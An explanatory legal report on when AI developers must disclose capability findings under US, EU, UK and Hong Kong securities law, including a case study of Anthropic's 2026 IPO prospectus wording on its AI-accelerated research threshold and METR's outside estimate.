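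On 11 April two New York newspapers reported rumors of a rich ore strike. The next day Texas Gulf issued a press release that called the reports exaggerated and said the drilling had produced only "preliminary indications that more drilling would be required." According to the SEC's experts, the company had already found between 6.2 and 8.3 million tons of ore. The company's experts denied that anyone could have calculated such a figure so early. On 16 April the company announced a strike of at least 25 million tons. Its shares closed at about $17 on the day drilling began, about $29 on the day before the announcement and $58 a month after it.

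The judges wrote that managers could use their business judgment to decide when to disclose, within the requirements of the SEC and the exchanges, and that the land purchases were a good reason to wait. But those who knew about the hole could not trade in the meantime, and the court held that the insiders who bought had violated Rule 10b-5.

Liability for the press release did not depend on whether Texas Gulf or its managers had profited from it. The company had spoken in a way likely to influence investors, so it had to avoid misleading them. The majority said the company could have described the known drilling results and made clear that they ran only to 10 April, but left the trial court to decide whether the release was misleading. In *Securities and Exchange Com'n v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co* (S.D.N.Y. 1970), the federal trial judge in Manhattan who had originally cleared the release found,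 after a new hearing, that it was misleading.

The Supreme Court later rejected the 1968 majority's view that carelessness was enough to violate Rule 10b-5. It required an intent to deceive, which lower courts generally take to include recklessness. That change partly addresses a concern of Judge Friendly, who agreed with the result in 1968 but warned that companies facing huge damages for a hasty press release would rather stay silent and let false rumors spread.

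The case is a good analogy for an unreleased model in several ways. A developer may also get one remarkable early result, have a good business reason to keep it quiet, and then be tempted to play it down after a leak. AI companies pay many of their staff in shares and options, so the problem of the February grants can arise with each new award.

The analogy is weaker on value and timing. Copper and zinc had market prices, and more drilling would eventually show how much ore there was. Testing can't show a developer what a model's abilities will earn, and a rival may match them within months. Texas Gulf also needed secrecy only until it had bought the land, whereas a developer may want to keep information from competitors indefinitely. Judge Moore anticipated this difficulty in his dissent. He asked when companies should disclose promising research results, given that investors could accuse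 them of concealment if they waited and of deception if the results came to nothing. The majority offered little answer beyond leaving the timing to business judgment.

### What the SEC's forms ask for

Item 303 of Regulation S-K requires a listed company to discuss, in its annual Form 10-K and quarterly Form 10-Q, known trends or uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income. The requirement could cover an unreleased model that will soon make the company's best-selling product obsolete, or one that has already cut its research costs substantially. It wouldn't normally cover a test score with no foreseeable effect on the business.

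Item 105 calls for the main factors that make an investment in the company risky. The usual mistake is to describe something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2018 Google found that a software fault had exposed users' private data on its social network, Google+. In its next quarterly reports, Google's parent, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 the federal appeals court in San Francisco allowed a shareholder suit over those reports to proceed. A developer that warns that its models "could" attack outside systems would be in a similar position if one of them had already done so and the incident was material.

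Companies must also file a Form 8-K within four business days of certain events, including major contracts, acquisitions and the departure of senior executives. No item on the form covers the discovery of a new capability. Most items cover events that are easy to recognize and date, whereas a capability usually becomes clear through a series of tests. A discovery may still require a filing indirectly, for example if it leads a major partner to terminate a contract.

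A company can announce a finding under Item 7.01 or Item 8.01. Item 7.01 is for information published to comply with Regulation FD, the rule against giving important news to selected investors first. Item 8.01 is for any other event the company thinks is important. Information under Item 8.01 counts as formally filed, but information under Item 7.01 generally doesn't. Filing brings extra liability and can automatically make the information part of a later offering document. Rule 10b-5 applies to both items, so a company can be liable for a misleading half-truth under either.

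Item 1.05, on cybersecurity incidents, imposes a more specific duty. A listed company must report an incident affecting its systems within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, and it can't unreasonably delay that decision. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC* (2026) found in January that the SEC had not withdrawn the rule, although it had dropped a prominent cybersecurity case against the software company SolarWinds. The theft of an unreleased model's files could trigger Item 1.05, but the developer's discovery that the model was exceptionally good at hacking would not.

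### Forecasts and public offerings

Congress gave listed companies some protection for forecasts in 1995. In a private lawsuit, a company generally isn't liable for a forward-looking statement if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds specific warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. This protection can cover "We expect to release the model in the spring", but not "the model has passed our safety tests", which is a claim about the present.

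This protection doesn't apply to initial public offerings, companies not yet subject to SEC reporting, or enforcement actions by the SEC. A private developer that forecasts progress during a funding round or in its IPO prospectus must rely on the courts' more general willingness to excuse forecasts that come with specific warnings.

The IPO brings the strictest liability. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets buyers sue if a registration statement contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact that the rules required. Hunton's *Omnicare Clarifies Standards for Liability for Statements of Opinion Under Section 11* explains that buyers don't have to show that the company intended to deceive them or that they relied on the statement. Goodwin's *Supreme Court Clarifies Liability Standard for Statements of Opinion* (2015) describes this as strict liability for the issuer. Directors and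 underwriters can defend themselves by proving that they investigated carefully.

The Court in Macquarie contrasted how Section 11 and Rule 10b-5 treat omissions. Investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5 solely because a company left a known trend out of its annual report, but buyers can sue under Section 11 if the company left the same trend out of its IPO registration statement. If a company sold 100 million shares at $80 and they were worth $60 when the buyers sued, Section 11 damages would be $2 billion, less any part of the fall that the company could show had other causes.

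A company about to go public also can't announce a finding whenever it likes. Before it files its registration statement, it generally may not make offers to the public, and the SEC treats publicity that raises interest in the shares as an offer. After filing, written offers must usually take the form of a prospectus that meets SEC rules. Google faced these limits in 2004, when *Playboy* published an interview with its founders shortly before the IPO. Google responded by adding the interview to its prospectus.

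An exception covers factual business information that a company regularly publishes for customers and others who aren't reading as investors. A developer that has published a safety report with each model for years can make better use of it than one that issues its first report a month before its IPO. In May 2026 the SEC proposed widening this exception and two related ones (Croke Fairchild, *SEC Proposed Reforms to Registered Offerings and Filer Status Framework*, 2026). Until the SEC adopts the change, a company should put a material finding in the prospectus before promoting it elsewhere.

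### Trade secrecy and redacted exhibits

Listed companies must attach their most important contracts to their filings as exhibits. Under Item 601 of Regulation S-K, they may redact a term only if it is not material and is the type of information they treat as private or confidential. A company therefore can't justify redacting a material term by calling it a trade secret. Companies no longer need permission in advance to redact, but SEC staff can ask to see the full version.

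Suppose a developer's contract with its cloud provider cuts the price of computing once a model reaches a certain score on a private test. The developer could probably redact the test questions and the scoring method. But if the price cut is large enough to matter to investors, the developer has to leave the cut and the condition that triggers it unredacted.

The same reasoning applies to half-truths. Trade secrecy can be a good reason to say nothing, as it was for Texas Gulf while it bought land, but it doesn't allow a company to publish only the flattering half of a result. If a full account would reveal too much about its methods, the company can describe the result in more general terms, as long as the description is fair. Companies have long found such disclosure uncomfortable. The congressional committee behind the 1934 securities law recalled that, only a few decades earlier, people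 had regarded a company's balance sheet as a trade secret.

### Different answers in Europe and Hong Kong

European law, by contrast, presumes disclosure. Article 17 of the EU Market Abuse Regulation requires listed companies to publish, as soon as possible, inside information that directly concerns them. Roughly, inside information is precise, nonpublic information that would be likely to have a significant effect on the share price. If a capability finding met this description, the company could keep it secret only under an exception.

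On 5 June 2026, the EU broadened an important exception to its disclosure rules, so companies now have to announce only the final event in a protracted process, not the intermediate steps (HSF Kramer, *Amendments to EU MAR*). *Inside Information in Protracted Processes after the Listing Act* (Ferrarini and Gargantini, 2026) points out that the ban on insider dealing hasn't changed, so an early step can still bar people who know about it from trading, even though the company may keep it quiet. The court in *Texas Gulf Sulphur* reached a similar conclusion.

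It isn't clear whether an evaluation result counts as an intermediate step. If managers mainly use it to decide whether to release a model, that decision looks like the final event. But if staff are already using the model to speed up research, a regulator might reasonably treat the finding as complete in itself. Jones Day's *Inside Information in Protracted Processes* (2026) reports that the European Commission adopted further rules on final events on 8 April 2026, and that companies must be able to justify their decisions to regulators on request. A developer should therefore record why it thinks the process is still going on.

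Even after the final event, a company may delay publication if three conditions hold. Immediate disclosure must be likely to harm the company's legitimate interests, and the company must be able to keep the information confidential. Until June, the third condition was that the delay must not be likely to mislead the public. Now the information must not be "in contrast" with the company's latest public communication on the same subject, according to Eubelius' *Listing Act*. A developer that had publicly promised an October launch could hardly delay disclosing a decision to cancel it. Arthur Cox's *EU MAR Reforms* (2026) notes that a company must still disclose an intermediate step once it can no longer keep it confidential.

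The United Kingdom kept its version of the regulation after leaving the EU and has not made the June changes. An intermediate step can still require prompt disclosure there unless the company meets the conditions for delay, including the older test that the delay must not be likely to mislead the public. A developer listed in both London and Paris would in practice have to follow the stricter UK timetable.

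Hong Kong also requires companies to disclose inside information as soon as reasonably practicable, but its Securities and Futures Ordinance has an express exception for trade secrets. The exception applies only if the company takes reasonable precautions to keep the information confidential and the information stays confidential. Guidance from the Securities and Futures Commission, the city's market regulator, describes trade secrets as things like inventions and manufacturing processes, and excludes a company's financial information and the commercial terms of its contracts.

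This matters to Zhipu and MiniMax, which are both listed there. Either company could probably use this exception to withhold a new training method. It is less clear that it could withhold the fact that an unreleased model was far ahead of its rivals, since that is a result of the method rather than the method itself. A decision to cancel a model that investors were expecting looks even less like a trade secret.

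### Recent SEC proposals and AI enforcement

None of the SEC's many 2026 proposals would create a duty to disclose capability findings. SEC chair Atkins opened a review of Regulation S-K in January. LexBlog's *Chair Atkins Addresses Materiality and Shareholder Proposal Reform* (2026) reported that the SEC had received more than 100 comment letters by July, some recommending that it add a general materiality qualifier. Such a qualifier would make little difference to most capability findings, because Items 105 and 303 already depend on materiality.

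A May proposal to let companies report every six months instead of every quarter would have more effect. Suppose a large company with a calendar financial year makes a material finding in mid-August, just after its summer report. Under the current rules, its next regular report is due by about 9 November. With half-yearly reporting, it could wait until its annual report, due around 1 March. Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026) noted on 1 September that the comment period had closed and that the proposal had met considerable opposition. The SEC's further proposals in November concerned executive pay, and Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) stressed that existing requirements remained in effect.

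In December 2025, the SEC's advisory committee recommended standard AI disclosures, though Gunderson Dettmer thinks the current SEC is unlikely to act on them. Companies would have to define what they mean by AI, describe their board's oversight of it, and report separately on its material effects on their internal operations and on consumers. The last requirement might cover an unreleased model that staff use heavily, but not one that the company has only tested.

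The SEC has focused its enforcement on companies that exaggerate their AI, a practice known as AI washing. In January 2025 it settled a case against Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated human order-taking, but people had to help with most orders. That April the SEC accused the founder of Nate, a private shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases, when contract workers were mostly making them by hand.

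AI-related SEC actions remain fairly rare. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) counted 23 in federal court since 2000. Most involved promotional schemes or supposed IPOs that never happened, and only three involved public companies, all small. Meanwhile, the number of S&P 500 companies mentioning AI in their filings rose from 55 in 2019 to 444 in 2024.

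A leading developer with a secret result is more likely to understate its abilities than to exaggerate them, because it may want to avoid alerting rivals or alarming regulators. The SEC's AI cases offer little guidance on understatement, but the Texas Gulf press release was an example of it. Shareholders who sell too cheaply because of a gloomy announcement can lose as much as those who buy because of an optimistic one.

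### A decision sequence

For a company with US investors, the decision can follow this order:

1. Record the finding, its date and the reasons for judging it material or not. If it is material, stop those who know about it from trading.
2. Check whether the company is selling or buying back its own securities, or is about to. If so, disclose the finding or postpone the transaction.
3. Compare the finding with what the company has already said, including in blog posts and safety reports. Correct anything that was false when made, and update anything that investors are probably still relying on.
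4. Check the next periodic report, the Form 8-K items and the rules of every exchange where the shares trade. A listing in London or Hong Kong may require an announcement that US law doesn't.
5. If nothing requires disclosure, decide whether there is a good business reason to wait, and set a date to look at the decision again.
6. Prepare for a leak. The company can decline to comment, provided it does so consistently and its exchange doesn't require a response, or it can publish the basic results with the date they were obtained. It should not try to calm the market with a vague denial.

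## Anthropic's 2026 prospectus and its threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic had to make most of these decisions within a few months in 2026. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but had not yet doubled its pace. It then filed two versions of its prospectus with different wording on the subject, and an outside evaluator published its own estimate. On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, which requires a doubling.

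### How Anthropic defines the threshold

The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The company would meet it by building models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). It would also meet it if AI progress accelerated dramatically, probably because AI was automating the research. The November statement concerned only the acceleration condition.

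To find a dramatic acceleration, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest rate the company sustained over at least three generations of models before such help became significant. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. Anthropic clarified the definition in April after readers questioned the wording, and said the change did not significantly alter the policy.

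In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3-fold in a normal year, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still grows only 3-fold, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labor the threshold implies. Research requires computing power for experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labor, so tripling progress without extra computing power takes about nine times as much labor. Cotra puts the required boost at roughly four to nine times, and perhaps ten once the easiest ideas have run out.

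The policy allows Anthropic to rely on expectations because benchmark trends lag behind the research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that by the time a trend shows faster progress, the research that produced the tested models is already over. However, outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen.

### The August estimates

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration by a factor of less than 2. It was less certain in the private version, which it shared with Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, California. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2 and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do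 exceed this factor of 2 overall."

METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not.

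METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic on this subject in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR objected in particular to the staff survey, which had a small sample and asked people to make judgments they tend to get wrong.

### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR then carried out a much larger assessment inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It could see test scores for unreleased models but did not ask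 to try the models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data.

METR published its findings on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval reflects uncertainty about each model's score, but not about which models to include or how to fit the trend. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most fit the data about equally well.

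Adding models from other developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later gains look larger.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought other non-AI factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that AI had raised their personal productivity about twelvefold, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

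Readers can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work.

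### How the wording of the prospectus changed

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, warned that the company might notice an acceleration only in hindsight. The amendment of 2 November updated the accounts and, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), added language about the threshold. Another amendment followed eight days later.

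| Version | Noticing an acceleration | The threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic "may not identify" one until afterward | No warning that it was imminent |
| 2 November | Adds that Anthropic had "in the past not identified" one until afterward | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it, but has not designated any current model as exceeding it |
| 10 November | Keeps the admission about the past | Anthropic has met it, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress; the line about current models is gone |

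Anthropic also wrote on 10 November that it was still assessing the data and the implications. It did not identify the future models or give the size or date of the acceleration it expected. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

The day before, Anthropic had written in the technical documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because this one is about a single model and the other is about the pace of progress across several. But an investor could easily have read the statement about the model as reassurance about the pace of progress.

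### Was the finding material?

The best evidence that the finding was material is the company's own business plan. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the original filing, that the core of the plan was to have AI improve itself, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if that failed. On that reading, evidence that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress would show investors whether the plan was working. Anthropic had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure, while its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion. It will struggle to pay for that capacity unless its models remain competitive.

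Investors might disagree about whether the news was good. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, observed that faster research supported the company's claim to a technical lead but could also bring safety constraints that slowed its commercial plans. Cheaper research may also lower the price of AI, leaving developers with less of the benefit. The finding can still be material, because a reasonable investor can care about a fact without being sure whether it is good or bad for the company.

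Under its safety policy, Anthropic also plans to respond to meeting the threshold by logging all critical AI development work, running ambitious security projects, and testing its models and safeguards more thoroughly. But it had launched the security projects by April, so crossing the threshold did not create all of the costs of these measures. The policy's more demanding measures are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own.

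The company's strongest argument is that investors already knew most of this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic had put the speedup at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier, and at about 1.7 in its documentation for a Haiku model. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called on the industry to slow down. On 5 November, the Associated Press reported METR's estimate in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). By 10 November, the main new information was that the company now accepted it had met its own definition.

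That acceptance still matters, because Anthropic had seen the redacted evidence and the public had not. Anthropic revised the paragraph twice in fifteen days, which suggests that it thought investors would want to know, although lawyers often add warnings to a prospectus without conceding that each one is material. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* counted more than 90 pages of risk disclosure in the original filing. The fact that the acceleration was close to a doubling was probably material to anyone trading Anthropic's shares privately between August and October. It is less clear whether the formal determination on 10 November was material.

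### Could the earlier statements have been half-truths?

The August report's phrase "less than 2" accurately described the central estimate, but it could have meant 1.2 as easily as 1.97. Readers needed to know how close the estimate was to 2, because 2 was the threshold. Critics can also point out that Anthropic omitted its own view that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Under the Omnicare ruling, such an omission could make even a sincere opinion misleading.

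Anthropic can reply that it publicly admitted to being less confident than before, and that it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Most METR researchers who looked at the question also leaned toward Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic gave the fuller version to METR, which was free to disagree publicly and did so before the IPO. A company trying to deceive investors would be unlikely to do that, so an investor suing under Rule 10b-5 would also have trouble proving intent or recklessness.

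METR was right that "roughly two" would have been better. It is uncertain whether "less than 2" was misleading enough to be unlawful, and a suit is unlikely to succeed because there was no obvious intent to mislead.

The original prospectus wording of 26 October had a clearer flaw. Anthropic told investors that it "may not" notice an acceleration in time, then disclosed a week later that it had already failed to do so. The shareholder suit against Alphabet over Google+ rested on a similar flaw. Anthropic knew about the 2025 acceleration when it filed in October, because it had discussed it in its August report, but a suit would have to establish when Anthropic realized that it had noticed too late.

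Critics could also attack the first amendment to the prospectus, filed on 2 November, which said that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The company was about to meet a test of the pace of progress across models, so a statement about individual models did not show how close it was. METR had finished its work at Anthropic four days earlier, and the company had a right to redact METR's report before it was published on 5 November, so it may well have seen METR's estimate by the time it filed. But the same amendment also warned that Anthropic might meet the threshold imminently, so it is hard to argue that the whole passage would have reassured a reader.

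Some critics would say that even the final wording, in the second amendment, was too cautious. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, wrote on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. If so, a statement that the company had met the threshold only on the basis of an expectation would understate what had happened.

METR's figures show how Anthropic could have seen progress at nearly twice the old rate and honestly concluded that it had not yet observed a doubling as its policy defines it. The policy compares actual progress with the rate Anthropic would have expected without significant help from AI. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, other factors alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times the old rate. Actual progress would then be about 1.6 times the rate expected without AI (1.9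 divided by 1.2). At the top of the confidence interval, the same calculation gives about 2.1, just over a doubling. This calculation is rough and depends on a guess about AI's share, and METR relied on redacted evidence as well as the index.

A better criticism is that the prospectus lacks detail. The statutory protection for forecasts does not cover an IPO, so Anthropic needed a sound basis for its expectation and specific warnings about it. It could probably have given a range for the expected acceleration, or a rough date, without revealing how it trains its models.

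### What the amendments corrected

Anthropic's best defense is that the amendments came before it sold any shares to the public. Section 11 of the Securities Act applies to the registration statement as it stood when it took effect, so buyers can't sue under it over a sentence the company had already corrected. Section 12 lets buyers sue over a misleading prospectus. Under Section 12, the SEC considers what investors had been told by the time they agreed to buy, and later corrections don't count.

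Investors had about a week to read the 10 November wording before they committed their money. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, still contained an estimated price range and a warning that the information was incomplete. If the version that took effect kept the disclosure about the threshold, the amendments cured the problem with the October wording and made the statement about current models irrelevant to the IPO.

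They could not help anyone who had already traded privately. Suppose an employee sold shares in September after reading that the acceleration was below 2, but would have held out for a higher price if they had known it was 1.97. The employee could sue under Rule 10b-5, but would have the same difficulty proving intent and would also have to prove that the missing information affected the value of the shares. The claim would be stronger if Anthropic itself had bought the shares.

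### Lawsuits, SEC comments and the share price

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on these disclosures, and the press had not reported a shareholder suit over them.

The SEC's view is also unclear. Its staff often send companies written comments on their registration statements, but normally release the letters no sooner than 20 business days after the statement takes effect, which for Anthropic means mid-December at the earliest. Rijo described the first amendment as an update to the accounts, not a response to SEC comments. Any letters should show whether the staff had also asked for the new language on acceleration.

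Anthropic had no public share price until 19 November, so share-price movements can't show whether the news was material. Anthropic fell about 4% on prediction markets in October, but Mowshowitz attributed that to its third-quarter revenue. The November amendments also combined the threshold with other important news. The first reported an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, and the second came on the day Anthropic set its price range, when it planned to raise around $61 billion, according to Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO*.

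Demand was strong after the disclosure. The price range on 17 November was $70 to $78 a share for 825 million shares. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that Anthropic eventually sold 980 million shares at $83, which was 12% above the middle of the range. Nobody can tell how much investors would have paid without the statement about the threshold.

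The later share price affects what buyers could recover under Section 11. The shares dropped below $83 within a week, Thomas Terrats wrote in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), so some early buyers may have sold at a loss. By 4 December they were about 45% above the offering price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). At that price, IPO buyers who had kept their shares would have no damages to claim, even if they could prove the prospectus was misleading.

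## Sharing results with investors, evaluators, customers and officials

Before its IPO, Anthropic could show METR a fuller version of its risk report, or tell one investor more than another, without then having to publish anything. Listed US companies have less freedom under Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"). If they give material nonpublic information to certain people in or around the securities markets, they must also give it to the public. Information is nonpublic until investors generally can get it, so a result can be nonpublic even if two thousand employees know it.

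When the SEC adopted Regulation FD in *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), it explained that companies had been warning favored analysts and fund managers about earnings, which let those recipients trade before everyone else. The SEC also worried that managers would use such information to reward analysts for favorable reports. Early access to an unreleased model would be a similar reward, since it is easy for the developer to give and few people can get it.

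### Which companies and speakers the rule covers

The SEC's *Regulation FD* (2000) applies to companies that have registered a class of securities with the SEC or must file regular reports with it. These include Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, since its IPO in November, Anthropic. OpenAI is exempt as long as it meets neither condition.

Regulation FD also exempts foreign private issuers, which are, roughly, foreign companies that Americans don't largely own and run. Alibaba and Baidu, which are listed in both the United States and Hong Kong, have long reported to the SEC as foreign private issuers. Either could brief an American fund manager about an unreleased model without breaching Regulation FD, although US anti-fraud law and Hong Kong's disclosure rules would still apply.

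Regulation FD covers statements by a company's senior officials, meaning directors, executive officers, investor relations and public relations officers, and people with similar jobs. It covers other staff only if they regularly talk to market professionals or shareholders. A chief scientist who joins the quarterly investor calls is therefore covered, but a research engineer who never deals with investors normally isn't. A senior official who directs an employee to make a selective disclosure is responsible for it, according to a guide to the rule from freewritings.law (2023).

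An employee who leaks information in breach of a duty to the company is not acting on its behalf, so the company isn't liable under Regulation FD. In answers to common questions, SEC staff (2010) applied this even to senior officials whom company policy does not authorize to speak to investors. Those officials may still be liable for insider trading.

### Which recipients trigger it

The rule applies when the recipient is one of the following:

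- a broker-dealer, including the analysts who work there
- an investment adviser or a large investment manager
- an investment company or hedge fund
- a shareholder who could foreseeably trade on the information.

The SEC's first proposal covered disclosures to anyone outside the company. Commenters objected that this would interfere with ordinary dealings with customers, suppliers, business partners and regulators, and the SEC narrowed the rule to disclosures to people likely to trade or to advise others on trading.

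Even these recipients fall outside the rule in some circumstances. In July 2026, eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, the government's online text, excluded disclosures to people who owe the company a duty of trust or confidence, such as its lawyers, investment bankers and accountants, and to people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential. It also excluded most communications made in a registered public offering, such as a company's meetings with prospective IPO investors. The original rule excluded credit rating agencies too, but the SEC removed that exclusion in 2010, so a listed developer that borrows to build data centers should get a confidentiality agreement before it shows a rating agency what its next model can do.

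Under the SEC staff answers, such an agreement needs only a promise to keep the information confidential, and the recipient doesn't also have to promise not to trade. A promise not to break securities law is not enough. The agreement can be oral, and the company can obtain it after the disclosure if the recipient hasn't yet traded or passed the information on.

The European Union and the United Kingdom have a broader rule than the United States. Under their market abuse regulations, a company that gives inside information to any third party in the normal course of business must publish it, unless the recipient owes a duty of confidentiality. Sharing inside information with a customer who owes no such duty can therefore require publication in the EU or the UK, even though it would not in the United States.

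### When and how the company must publish

If the selective disclosure is intentional, the company must publish the information simultaneously. A disclosure is intentional, even if unplanned, when the speaker knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information is both material and nonpublic. The SEC staff gave the example of a chief executive who enters a private meeting with analysts intending to avoid a subject, then decides to discuss it because of how the conversation is going. Her disclosure is intentional because she knows that the information is material and nonpublic.

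A company has more time to publish when the disclosure was unintentional. It must publish as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 24 hours or the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. This period begins once a senior official has learned of the disclosure and has realized, or recklessly failed to realize, that the information was material and nonpublic.

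Companies can publish by filing or furnishing a Form 8-K, or by any other method that can reasonably be expected to reach the public widely without excluding anyone. A press release through a major news service usually qualifies, as does a publicly announced conference call that anyone can join. A speech at a meeting open to the public doesn't qualify unless the company also broadcasts or webcasts it. A chief scientist's talk at a research conference, even one with hundreds of attendees, could fail to qualify for the same reason.

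A company may announce material news on social media if it has told investors in advance which accounts it will use. The SEC accepted this in a 2013 report, after investigating a post by Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings. In 2012 he had written on his personal Facebook page that customers had watched more than a billion hours of video in a month. The SEC brought no case, but it was much more doubtful about the use of executives' personal accounts. In 2024 it fined DraftKings, a betting company, $200,000 after the company's public relations firm posted on the chief executive's accounts that growth was still strong. The PR firm soon deleted the posts, but DraftKings took seven days to give all investors the same information.

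AI developers often announce results through researchers' personal social media accounts or in technical documents hundreds of pages long, and neither is a safe way to comply with disclosure rules. The SEC staff allow companies to use a regular SEC filing instead of a Form 8-K, but warn them not to bury the information or scatter it through the document. A developer should take the same care with a safety report on its website, and should also issue a press release that states the important result at the top.

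Only the SEC can enforce Regulation FD. It can seek an injunction or a fine, and can bring cases against individuals. Investors can't sue over a company's failure to publish information that only this rule requires, because that failure doesn't count as a violation of Rule 10b-5. They can still sue on other grounds, for example if the announcement that follows a selective disclosure is a half-truth.

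### A score revealed at dinner

Suppose the head of research at a listed developer, who often meets investors, attends a dinner for fund managers in New York. At 7 p.m. on a Friday, she mentions that an unreleased model scored 71% on the company's main coding test. She believes the score was published that morning, but the company had postponed the announcement. The chief financial officer, seated beside her, immediately realizes the mistake and knows that the score is material. None of the guests has agreed to keep anything confidential.

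Twenty-four hours later is 7 p.m. on Saturday. The New York Stock Exchange next opens at 9:30 a.m. on Monday, which is later, so that is the outer limit. The company has 62.5 hours. The answer changes with the time at which a senior official finds out:

| Senior official finds out | 24 hours later | Next market opening | Outer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 7 p.m. | Saturday, 7 p.m. | Monday, 9:30 a.m. | Monday, 9:30 a.m. |
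| Friday, 7 p.m., before a Monday market holiday | Saturday, 7 p.m. | Tuesday, 9:30 a.m. | Tuesday, 9:30 a.m. |
| Sunday, 8 p.m. | Monday, 8 p.m. | Monday, 9:30 a.m. | Monday, 8 p.m. |
| Monday, 11 a.m. | Tuesday, 11 a.m. | Tuesday, 9:30 a.m. | Tuesday, 11 a.m. |

The company shouldn't plan to use all of this time, because it must publish as soon as reasonably practicable. It has a draft announcement, so it could probably publish on Saturday. The guests may also be able to trade before the exchange opens on Monday. Meanwhile, the chief financial officer can ask them to keep the score confidential. If they all agree before any of them trades or passes it on, Regulation FD no longer requires publication.

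If the head of research had known that the score was material and unpublished, the company would have been in breach as soon as she spoke, with no grace period. It should still publish quickly, because the SEC takes speed into account. In a 2009 case, the agency fined a chief financial officer $25,000 but took no action against the company, which had promptly published the information and cooperated.

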